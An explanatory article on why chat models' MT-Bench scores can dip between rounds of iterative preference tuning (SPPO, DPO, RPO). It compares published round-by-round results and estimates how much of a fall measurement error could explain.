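# Why chat benchmark scores can fall between rounds of preference tuning

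## How chat models are tuned in rounds and scored

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a chat model learns from comparisons between answers. Developers often repeat it in rounds, each starting from the model produced by the previous round. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds on one model and tested it on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark in which a language model marks answers from 1 to 10. The model's average score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round, then rose to 7.49 after the second and 7.59 after the third.

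The model's MT-Bench score was below its starting point after each of the first two rounds, but above it after the third. Its scores on two other chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, rose every round. Wu and colleagues wrote that they were "not certain why" the MT-Bench score had dropped. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), shares most of its parts with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is older and more common. DPO repeated in rounds is called iterative DPO.

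### What the training optimises

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

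The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. People can do the marking, but tens of thousands of new pairs per round would take them a great deal of work, so most round-based recipes use a preference model, a separate network trained to predict which answer people would choose. Training also penalises the policy for departing from the reference policy, which is a frozen model.

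Most methods also need a rule that connects comparisons with scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that answer y beats answer y′ on prompt x. The reward r(x,y) is a single number that scores an answer's quality, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. If they differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. A preference model that scores each answer separately in this way is called a reward model.

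With a reward in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy towards the highest-scoring answers. But the reward is only an estimate of what people like, so the standard objective charges a price for moving away from the reference policy. In the notation of He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

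Here 𝔼 stands for an average, ρ for the distribution of prompts and π_ref for the reference policy. The first term is the average reward of the new policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the new policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies agree exactly. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small β allows large changes.

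This objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where π* is the best policy and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The ideal policy therefore keeps the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If β is 0.1, an answer with 0.1 more reward than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, since it is a sum over every possible answer.

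Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this in 2023 with DPO. They turned the solution inside out, writing the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term containing Z(x), and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The Z(x) term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model during training:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

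The symbols y_w and y_l stand for the winner and the loser of a preference pair. Each fraction is the probability the policy gives an answer divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. At the start of a round the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's, which can happen even while both answers become less likely. SPPO uses the same two log-ratios but fits each to an estimated win rate. Wu and colleagues write 1/η where the formulas above have β.

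### One round, step by step

The SPPO series started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters. Wu and colleagues followed a recipe that Snorkel had used for iterative DPO. They took about 60,000 prompts, without their answers, from the public UltraFeedback collection and split the prompts into three portions, one for each round.

At the start of a round, the current policy generates five answers to each of the round's roughly 20,000 prompts. It samples them with different random seeds, so the answers differ, and at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

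Wu and colleagues then ranked the answers with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the policy they were training. They chose it as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency, citing tests in which it outperformed most reward models built on language models and came close to one with 13 billion parameters. Unlike a reward model, which scores each answer separately, PairRM takes a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and returns a relative score s(y, y′; x), where σ(s) is the probability that y is the better answer. PairRM may favour A over B, B over C and C over A, a loop that the Bradley-Terry model rules out. To get a ranking despite such loops, the researchers averaged each answer's relative scores against all five samples.

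The answers with the highest and lowest averages became the winner and loser of the pair. The three in the middle were not used as training examples, but they still affected SPPO indirectly, because it estimates each kept answer's win rate as its average chance of beating the five samples. DPO uses only the label for which of the two answers is better.

Then the model trains on the pairs. Wu and colleagues carried forward the model from the first pass over the portion, with batches of 64 and a very low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is about 310 updates per round if each prompt counts as one example. The new model then writes the answers for the next round and becomes the next reference policy, so the penalty in round three ties the model to the model produced in round two and no longer directly to the starting model. He and colleagues describe the same arrangement as the general framework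 for iterative preference optimisation.

The answers, the reference policy and the portion of prompts change each round, but PairRM's weights stay fixed. Any quirk in its rankings therefore pushes in the same direction each time, on answers that earlier rounds have already shifted. The researchers also chose their training settings using PairRM's estimates of win rates on held-out prompts. They used neither MT-Bench nor its judge in this process, so a round could succeed by PairRM's measure and still lower the MT-Bench score.

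Other round-based methods arrange these parts differently. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, which Wu and colleagues use as a comparison, the model ranks its own answers, so the preference model changes along with the policy. Another method always treats a human-written answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser. Direct Nash Optimization added GPT-4's answers to the training data and used GPT-4 to do the scoring. A dip in scores under one of these methods may have a different cause from a dip under a fixed preference model.

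### How each benchmark produces a score

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote ten questions by hand for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, STEM knowledge, and humanities and social science knowledge. Every question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. One math question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model that gets the first turn right already has the answer to the second, and a mistake in the first turn can carry over.

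The evaluation judge, GPT-4 in the original design, is given the question and one model's answer, writes a short explanation and gives a mark from 1 to 10. For the second turn, it is given the whole conversation and told to focus on the second answer. In an early design that split the turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 mixed up the earlier answers. For some questions, including math questions, the judge is also given a reference answer, which GPT-4 generated beforehand without access to the model's answer. In a test that compared two models' answers to ten math questions, with each pair judged in both orders, reference answers reduced GPT-4's wrong verdicts from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

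The final score is the plain average of 160 marks, so every turn has the same weight. Each category makes up an eighth of the total, so a one-point drop in one category's average lowers the score by 0.125. The score fell by 0.30 in the first SPPO round, a total of 48 points across the 160 marks. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues reported 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. They also warned that absolute marks are likely to shift more than head-to-head verdicts when the judge model changes, which matters when comparing scores from different papers.

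AlpacaEval 2.0 tests models on 805 single-turn instructions chosen to resemble what users typed into an early web demo (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the two answers, in random order, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so a model that matched the opponent exactly would score 50%.

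Raw win rates reward length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible the figure rose to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\mathrm{len}}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta\mathrm{len})}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

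In this formula, q is the predicted chance that the tested model m beats the opponent b on instruction x. The θ terms represent the general strength of each model. Δlen is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation (std), and φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on it. The tanh function flattens the effect, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra length has little further effect. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms measure how much each model's results depend on it.

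The researchers calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all 805 instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. This correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The scores were still somewhat sensitive to length, but the ranking of models agreed better with human votes. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

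Arena-Hard takes its questions from that website. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user prompts, removed duplicates, non-English text and multi-turn conversations, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers then drew 250 of the high-scoring topics at random and took two prompts from each. The resulting 500 prompts lean towards well-defined technical problems.

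For each prompt, the judge first writes its own solution, then compares the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 (GPT-4-0314) on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley-Terry fit, this time over whole models instead of single answers, converts the judgments into a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

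Li and colleagues also measured how well each benchmark distinguishes models by counting the pairs among 20 leading models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. They wrote that such separation matters, for example, when comparing checkpoints from one training run, which is similar to comparing models from successive rounds of preference tuning.

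MT-Bench is therefore the worst of the three at telling models apart, and it is the only one with a follow-up question. If a model gets better at single prompts but worse at continuing a conversation, its AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores could rise while its MT-Bench average falls, with all three scores accurate.

### MT-Bench in 2026 and its successors

MT-Bench mattered most when DPO was new. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post about the early DPO models Zephyr and Tülu 2, called MT-Bench and AlpacaEval the best available proxies for whether people like a model, although both had clear problems. It also noted that researchers often attributed small MT-Bench differences between training settings to noise.

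The strongest models have since come close to the top of the scale. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports scores above 9 out of 10 for frontier models, and Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, describe the benchmark as "being saturated". Small models could score highly on parts of it earlier. He and colleagues reported an average of 9.57 after tuning the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, but this covered only five of the eight categories, so it is not comparable to a full MT-Bench score. Saturation does not explain the SPPO dip, since those scores were between 7.2 and 7.6, well below the maximum.

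Researchers have proposed many replacements with longer conversations. MT-Bench-101 covers 13 abilities in dialogues of up to six turns. MT-Eval's dialogues average about seven turns and cover four types of interaction, though Graf and colleagues count it, too, among the benchmarks whose scores are nearing the maximum. MultiChallenge tests four recurring difficulties and gives the judge a separate rubric for each test case. *SEQUOR* (2026) has the longest conversations of these, at 50 turns. The user's constraints keep changing, and the model gets no feedback on whether it has followed them.

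A proposal in a research paper is weak evidence of what developers report about their own models. Graf and colleagues cite length-controlled AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, as the chat evaluation for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. That evaluation is still single-turn, and they add that open training recipes rely mainly on single-turn data.

The TurnWiseEval benchmark is designed to measure conversational skill separately from general skill. It takes instructions from AlpacaEval and adds related questions and answers before them, for up to eight user turns in all. The final request makes sense by itself, so an answer given late in a conversation can be compared with an answer to the same request alone. In one version, the comparison answer comes from an older GPT-4 Turbo that sees only the final request. In the other, it comes from the tested model itself,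 also given only the final request, so a win rate below 50% means that the conversation made the model worse. On this second version, GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, Olmo 3 7B 38.9% and Qwen 3 8B 53.2%.

The earlier answers in each conversation come from the older GPT-4 Turbo, no matter which model is being tested. This makes models easier to compare, but unlike on MT-Bench, a model doesn't have to continue from its own first answer and any mistakes in it.

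Graf and colleagues also give scores for separate training stages of Olmo 3 7B. The first row shows the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The other two rows show it after further training with DPO.

| Olmo 3 7B after | TurnWiseEval, against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | TurnWiseEval, against itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0 | 23.9 | 30.1 |
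| DPO on single-turn pairs only | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| DPO with 20,000 multi-turn conversations added | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.2 |

Preference tuning on single prompts improved the model's score in conversation here by more percentage points than it improved the single-turn score. It only slightly narrowed the gap between how well the model answered in conversation and how well it answered without earlier turns. The gap narrowed much further once the training data included conversations. These scores cover only one DPO stage, so they can't show a dip and recovery across rounds.

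## Published scores round by round

Researchers have scored chat models after every round in several runs, including Wu and colleagues' run on Mistral-7B. The same paper gives a matching series of scores for iterative DPO. In *S-SPPO* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues scored three models that Wu and colleagues had released from a run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with eight billion parameters. They also trained both starting models with S-SPPO, a variant of SPPO that weakens the training signal when the winning and losing responses mean nearly the same thing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives scores after each stage of tuning for a much larger model, with 340 billion parameters.

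| Series | Starting model | Preference model | Prompts | MT-Bench judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO and iterative DPO on Mistral | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | UltraFeedback, about 20,000 new prompts a round | GPT-4 |
| SPPO on Llama | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | UltraFeedback, same split | GPT-4 |
| S-SPPO | Both of the above | PairRM | UltraFeedback, split in three | GPT-4 |
| Nemotron-4 | Nemotron-4 340B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, or a check against the correct answer where one exists | Synthetic one-turn and two-turn prompts, real user prompts, maths exercises | GPT-4 Turbo, with corrected reference answers |

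The win rates below are length-controlled percentages from AlpacaEval 2.0, and a dash marks a missing score. The IFEval benchmark uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions such as a required number of paragraphs.

| Series and benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO on Mistral, MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |
| SPPO on Mistral, win rate | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
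| SPPO on Mistral, Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| Iterative DPO on Mistral, MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.02 | 7.06 | 7.09 |
| Iterative DPO on Mistral, win rate | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| S-SPPO on Mistral, MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.55 | 7.55 | 7.66 |
| SPPO on Llama, MT-Bench | – | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| SPPO on Llama, win rate | 22.92 | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 |
| SPPO on Llama, Arena-Hard | – | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
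| S-SPPO on Llama, MT-Bench | – | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| Nemotron-4, MT-Bench | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| Nemotron-4, IFEval | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

### Mistral-7B

In the SPPO series, the MT-Bench score fell most in round one, when the other scores rose most. The length-controlled win rate rose by almost 8 percentage points in that round and by about 2 in each later round. Arena-Hard rose by 6.1 points in round one, then by 1.7 and 2.9. The MT-Bench score recovered as the gains in the model's single-turn answers slowed.

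Wu and colleagues introduced the results on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard by writing that performance "consistently improves throughout all iterations". That is true of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the score rose from each tuned model to the next, but it fell between the starting model and the first tuned one, a drop they could not explain.

It also doesn't hold on a fourth test they used, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six sets of questions with known answers. SPPO's average there started at 65.74 and was 66.67, 66.75 and 66.40 after rounds one, two and three. In round one the leaderboard average rose while the MT-Bench score fell, and in round three the average fell while the MT-Bench score rose. Wu and colleagues suggested that the late decline on the leaderboard was due to an "alignment tax", meaning that training towards human preferences can reduce some of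 a model's general ability. To explain the MT-Bench dip as well, that loss would have to appear in different rounds on different benchmarks.

The iterative DPO run used the same prompts, preference model and method of choosing settings as SPPO, and changed only the loss function. Its MT-Bench score fell by 0.49 in round one, more than SPPO's did, and recovered only 0.07 over the next two rounds. Its AlpacaEval win rate peaked in round two. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems within the leaderboard, dropped from 41.93% to 32.30%, mostly in the last round. PairRM, the preference model that guided the training, nevertheless rated each new DPO model above the one before, so its ratings did not reflect these declines.

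A model from Snorkel, the company whose recipe Wu and colleagues followed, counts against the idea that DPO causes a lasting loss which SPPO avoids. Snorkel also ran three rounds of iterative DPO from the same Mistral model, with PairRM and the same split of prompts. When Wu and colleagues tested the finished model, it scored 7.58 on MT-Bench, against 7.09 for their own DPO run. This gap of 0.49 between two runs of nominally the same method is as large as the fall they were trying to understand, and it could come from training settings, chance or both. They tested only Snorkel's final model, so their results don't show whether its score fell in an earlier round. SPPO's final score was 0.01 higher than Snorkel's, a difference of about two points in total across MT-Bench's 160 marks.

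The S-SPPO scores on Mistral never fall below the starting score. Chen and colleagues used the same preference model, prompt source, batch size and learning rate as the SPPO run, so those choices don't make a dip inevitable. After round one, S-SPPO scored 0.34 higher than SPPO on MT-Bench but slightly lower on AlpacaEval, with a length-controlled win rate of 24.28% against 24.79%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the change in method, because Chen and colleagues copied the SPPO scores on Mistral from the original paper and did not judge both sets of answers in one session.

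### Llama-3-8B

Wu and colleagues published AlpacaEval and leaderboard scores for each round of SPPO on Llama. Both rose every round, with the leaderboard average going from 68.37 to 70.29. Wu and colleagues did not report MT-Bench or Arena-Hard scores, but Chen and colleagues ran the released models on both benchmarks and found that the scores fell from round to round.

MT-Bench scores fell by only 0.04 a round, a total of six to seven points over 160 marks. Arena-Hard scores fell from 31.0 to 29.8 between rounds one and three. Chen and colleagues call this a "severe performance collapse", which is much too strong for a loss of 1.2 percentage points. They also scored the models on AlpacaEval with a second version of the GPT-4 Turbo judge, and the length-controlled win rate again rose every round, from 35.69% to 42.24% and then 44.79%. The increase therefore doesn't depend on which of the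 two judges is used.

The missing score for the starting model is a more serious gap. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct would score 7.7 under the same conditions, the models from all three rounds improved on it, but the gain gradually shrank. If it would score 8.1, all three models were worse than the starting model. A starting score from another paper would not reliably show which is true, because evaluations of the same model can differ between teams. When Chen and colleagues ran the first SPPO model on Mistral through AlpacaEval, its answers averaged 2,028 characters, while Wu and colleagues had reported 1,855.

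On Mistral, Arena-Hard rose in the round when MT-Bench fell, so trouble with follow-up questions could fully explain the MT-Bench drop. On Llama, however, both scores fell after round one. If those declines are real, at least part of the cause must also affect answers to single prompts.

In the S-SPPO series on the same Llama model, MT-Bench scores over the three rounds rose from 8.03 to 8.21 to 8.22, and Arena-Hard scores rose from 30.0 to 30.6 to 31.5. The two methods had nearly equal MT-Bench scores after round one but differed by 0.29 after round three.

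### Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA tuned its model in more stages than the other teams. Fine-tuning on coding examples left the model at 6.79 on MT-Bench, and further fine-tuning on a general mixture raised the score to 7.99. DPO on 160,000 preference pairs then lowered it to 7.90, which NVIDIA called a slight drop, while the other benchmarks it tracked rose a little. NVIDIA also noted that long DPO training tended to overfit, and that a gain on one measure, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another.

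The three rounds after that used reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a method that NVIDIA introduced in the report. Unlike DPO, RPO uses the size of the difference between the two answers' rewards. In the notation used earlier, with r* for the reward model's score, let

$$a = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}, \qquad b = r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)$$

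Here a is the gap that the policy has opened between winner and loser, and b is the gap that the reward model sees between them. The main part of the RPO loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

This is the KL divergence between two predictions of who wins, one based on b and the other on a. It is zero when a equals b. If the reward model scores the winner only 0.2 higher, training aims for a gap of 0.2, and a wider gap increases the loss. DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. NVIDIA argued that this makes DPO overfit and "unlearn" good answers that lost by a small margin. NVIDIA also added a small term to both DPO and RPO that rewards the policy for giving the winning answers a high probability.

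RPO raised MT-Bench by 0.31 and IFEval by 16.5 percentage points in its first round. NVIDIA wrote that the model "keeps improving" with further rounds, and two benchmarks, GSM8K and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, did rise every time. MT-Bench peaked in the second round and fell by 0.09 in the third, the same amount it had lost in the DPO stage. HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 70.7 to 68.3 in the second round and then rose to 73.2.

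RPO's rounds also differ from SPPO's. In both methods, each round starts from the previous model and uses it as the reference policy. But SPPO uses new prompts and new answers every round, while NVIDIA describes a single set of 300,000 preference examples for RPO, with answers from a variety of intermediate models. An explanation of Nemotron-4's third-round fall therefore can't rely on new prompts.

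NVIDIA's MT-Bench scores are not on the same scale as the others. NVIDIA found that 13 of the 30 reference answers for reasoning, maths and coding questions were wrong, and corrected them. With the corrected answers and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, scores averaged about 0.8 lower than on the original benchmark. MT-Bench was also less independent of NVIDIA's training than of SPPO's, because NVIDIA generated some of its harder preference pairs with whichever of its models did best on MT-Bench.

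### Repeated runs and live users

Each series so far comes from a single training run. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times with each of several methods and averaged the scores. They still found that the methods "do not improve monotonically on every metric". XPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss to encourage less familiar answers, dipped on AlpacaEval in round two and then recovered. INPO, which like SPPO treats tuning as a game between policies, fell from 52.37 to 50.83 on Arena-Hard in round three. One unlucky run distorts a three-run average less than it distorts a single series, so these drops are stronger evidence that scores can fall partway through training.

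Meta has a longer record, based on human behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta collected new conversations, trained new reward models and tuned the chat model with supervised examples, DPO and reinforcement learning. It tested eight versions on live users for seven days each, and seven of the eight increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement over the baseline.

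Engagement is different from answer quality, and each version changed too many things at once to trace a setback to any one of them. The record probably also understates how often a round goes wrong, because Nie and colleagues compared candidate models before each release and deployed only the best to live users.

### Sorting the falls by shape

The proposed causes of a fall predict different patterns over time, which makes the shape of each series useful evidence.

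SPPO on Mistral shows the clearest dip and recovery. Its score fell immediately, then rose above its starting point under the same method. Nemotron-4 looks similar when measured from its pre-DPO score of 7.99, but NVIDIA switched from DPO to RPO between the fall and the recovery, so the change of method could explain the rebound. The score in Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO run also fell early, but it stayed down.

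SPPO on Llama shows a steady fall on both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, with the caution that the series starts only after round one.

When other benchmarks are included, the most common falls are late ones, which follow at least one round of gains. Examples are Nemotron-4 on MT-Bench, INPO on Arena-Hard, iterative DPO on AlpacaEval, and SPPO's leaderboard average on Mistral. Wu and colleagues also found a late fall with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. IPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 17.11% to 23.78% in round one, then fell to 21.08% and 20.06% in the next two rounds.

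Over-optimisation should usually lower scores in later rounds. Quality rises at first because the preference model's rankings are still a good guide, but the model's errors matter more as the policy learns to exploit them. This makes it hard to explain an immediate drop on MT-Bench followed by a recovery, with PairRM unchanged throughout. If each update damages the model slightly, scores should fall steadily unless later rounds repair the damage.

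Distribution shift can affect the score in any round. SPPO uses a new portion of the prompts each round, so one badly matched portion could lower the score and the next could raise it again.

Measurement error can affect the score in any round. It can also produce an apparent dip and recovery on its own, because a score that is low by chance will usually be followed by a higher one.

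## How much of a fall can be measurement error

A benchmark score is an estimate, and scoring the same model again usually gives a slightly different number. A model can therefore score lower after a round of tuning that improved it. SPPO's MT-Bench score fell by 0.30 in the first round, and whether that fall needs to be explained by the training depends on how large these chance differences are.

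Measurement error arises in several ways. The benchmark's 80 questions are a small sample of what users might ask, and a different 80 could favour a different model. The model samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and get it wrong on the next. The judge may give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on another. Developers also replace judge models with newer versions that mark more strictly or generously.

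Training is also partly random, so a model can score lower than its predecessor because it really is worse, even if its training method improves most models. Wu and colleagues report one training run per method, so their scores are better evidence about those particular models than about SPPO or DPO in general.

### The error of a difference between two models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an imaginary, endless pool. He splits a model's score on a question into x, the average it would get over many attempts, and a random part with variance σ², the luck of a single attempt. With n questions, the variance of the benchmark average is

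$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder than others. The second comes from the sampling of answers and, on MT-Bench, also from the judge's inconsistency.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. If s is the standard deviation of those changes, the standard error of the average change is

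$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured change. If the interval includes zero, chance is a reasonable explanation for the change. Pairing the scores helps because a hard maths problem lowers both models' marks, so its difficulty mostly cancels in the subtraction.

For MT-Bench, the judge gives 160 marks, but n is 80 because the two turns of each question are related. The calculation should therefore use the change in each question's two-turn average. Treating related marks as independent understates the error. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

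Wu and colleagues' results have no error bars or question-by-question marks, so the values of s below are assumptions.

| Assumed s | Standard error | 95% interval | SPPO's first-round fall, 0.30 | SPPO's final gain over the start, 0.08 | Iterative DPO's first-round fall, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.11 | ±0.22 | Established | Not established | Established |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | ±0.33 | Not established | Not established | Established |
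| 2.0 | 0.22 | ±0.44 | Not established | Not established | Established |

The standard deviation s of the per-question score changes would be 1.0 if a quarter of the questions moved by two points, half of them up and half down, and the rest didn't change. It would be 1.5 if that quarter moved by three points. The fall of 0.30 is distinguishable from zero only if s is below about 1.37. For the final gain of 0.08, s would have to be below 0.37, which is hard to believe when the answers are sampled afresh and a language model marks them. The evidence that SPPO's last model beats its first on MT-Bench is therefore weaker than the evidence that the score fell in between.

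### Estimating the missing number

Published scores allow two rough estimates of s. The first uses the spread of scores across questions. In tests by He and colleagues, the same starting model averaged 9.14 on five general categories and 7.64 overall, so it must have averaged about 5.1 on the other three, which were maths, coding and reasoning. That gap alone means the question scores have a standard deviation of at least 1.9.

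Pairing removes more of this spread when the two models' question scores are more closely correlated. If both models have a spread of 1.9 and the correlation is 0.7, s is about 1.5. With a correlation of 0.87, s is about 1.0. Without pairing, the interval around a difference would be at least ±0.60, too wide to establish even the DPO fall.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's scores. Here that would put s at about 1.9 and the SPPO fall well within the range of chance, but 1.9 is probably too high for two versions of the same chat model. Wang's rule is for tests with right and wrong answers, where a small slip can lose the whole mark, while an MT-Bench judge can deduct a single point.

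The second estimate comes from score changes between successive tuned models in five series: Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO run, the Llama run of SPPO, both S-SPPO runs, and He and colleagues' own iterative DPO run on Mistral, which scored 7.63, 7.52 and 7.43 on MT-Bench. The ten changes in these series have a root-mean-square size of 0.08. Adding the two changes in the SPPO series on Mistral raises this to 0.12. If random error were much larger, the scores should vary more, unless real changes happened to cancel it. Errors of 0.08 and 0.12 correspond to s of about 0.75 and 1.0.

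By this estimate, the fall of 0.30 is 2.5 to 4 times the usual error, so random variation in answering and judging probably doesn't explain all of it. The estimate is rough because it is based on a dozen changes from three research teams. It also leaves out error from the choice of questions, since every score in it comes from the same 80 questions.

Wang objects to training curves, which plot a model's score during training, because repeated tests on one set of questions show the noise from generating new answers but not the noise from choosing those questions. In his example, two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right, and each model gives the same answers every time. Rerunning the test would produce no variation, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

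The choice of questions matters less when the models are similar. In one comparison, Wang tested two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The error from choosing questions was about a sixth of the error from generating answers. If successive SPPO models behave alike, the second estimate leaves out little error. But if a round of tuning improves some kinds of answer and worsens others, the mix of questions matters more, and a benchmark with a different mix could show a smaller fall or none.

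### False falls in a rising series

Suppose each round truly improves a model by 0.1 on MT-Bench, and the standard error of each comparison is 0.17. The measured score would then fall about 28% of the time. With a standard error of 0.12, it would still fall about 20% of the time.

A three-round series has three chances to show a fall. With an error of 0.17, a steadily improving model would show at least one apparent fall in about 62% of such series if the comparisons were independent. Neighbouring comparisons share a score, however, which raises the chance to about 70% if the errors in the four scores are independent and equally large.

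*ReasonBENCH* (2025) shows similar reversals in repeated tests of reasoning. The best model beat its nearest competitor in only 88% of head-to-head runs, and the best prompting strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77%.

The size of the SPPO fall is more informative than the fact that it happened. If the true gain were 0.1 and the error 0.17, the chance of measuring a fall of 0.30 or more in a given round would be about 1%. An unchanged or slightly worse model is therefore much more plausible than one that improved as steadily as its AlpacaEval scores suggest.

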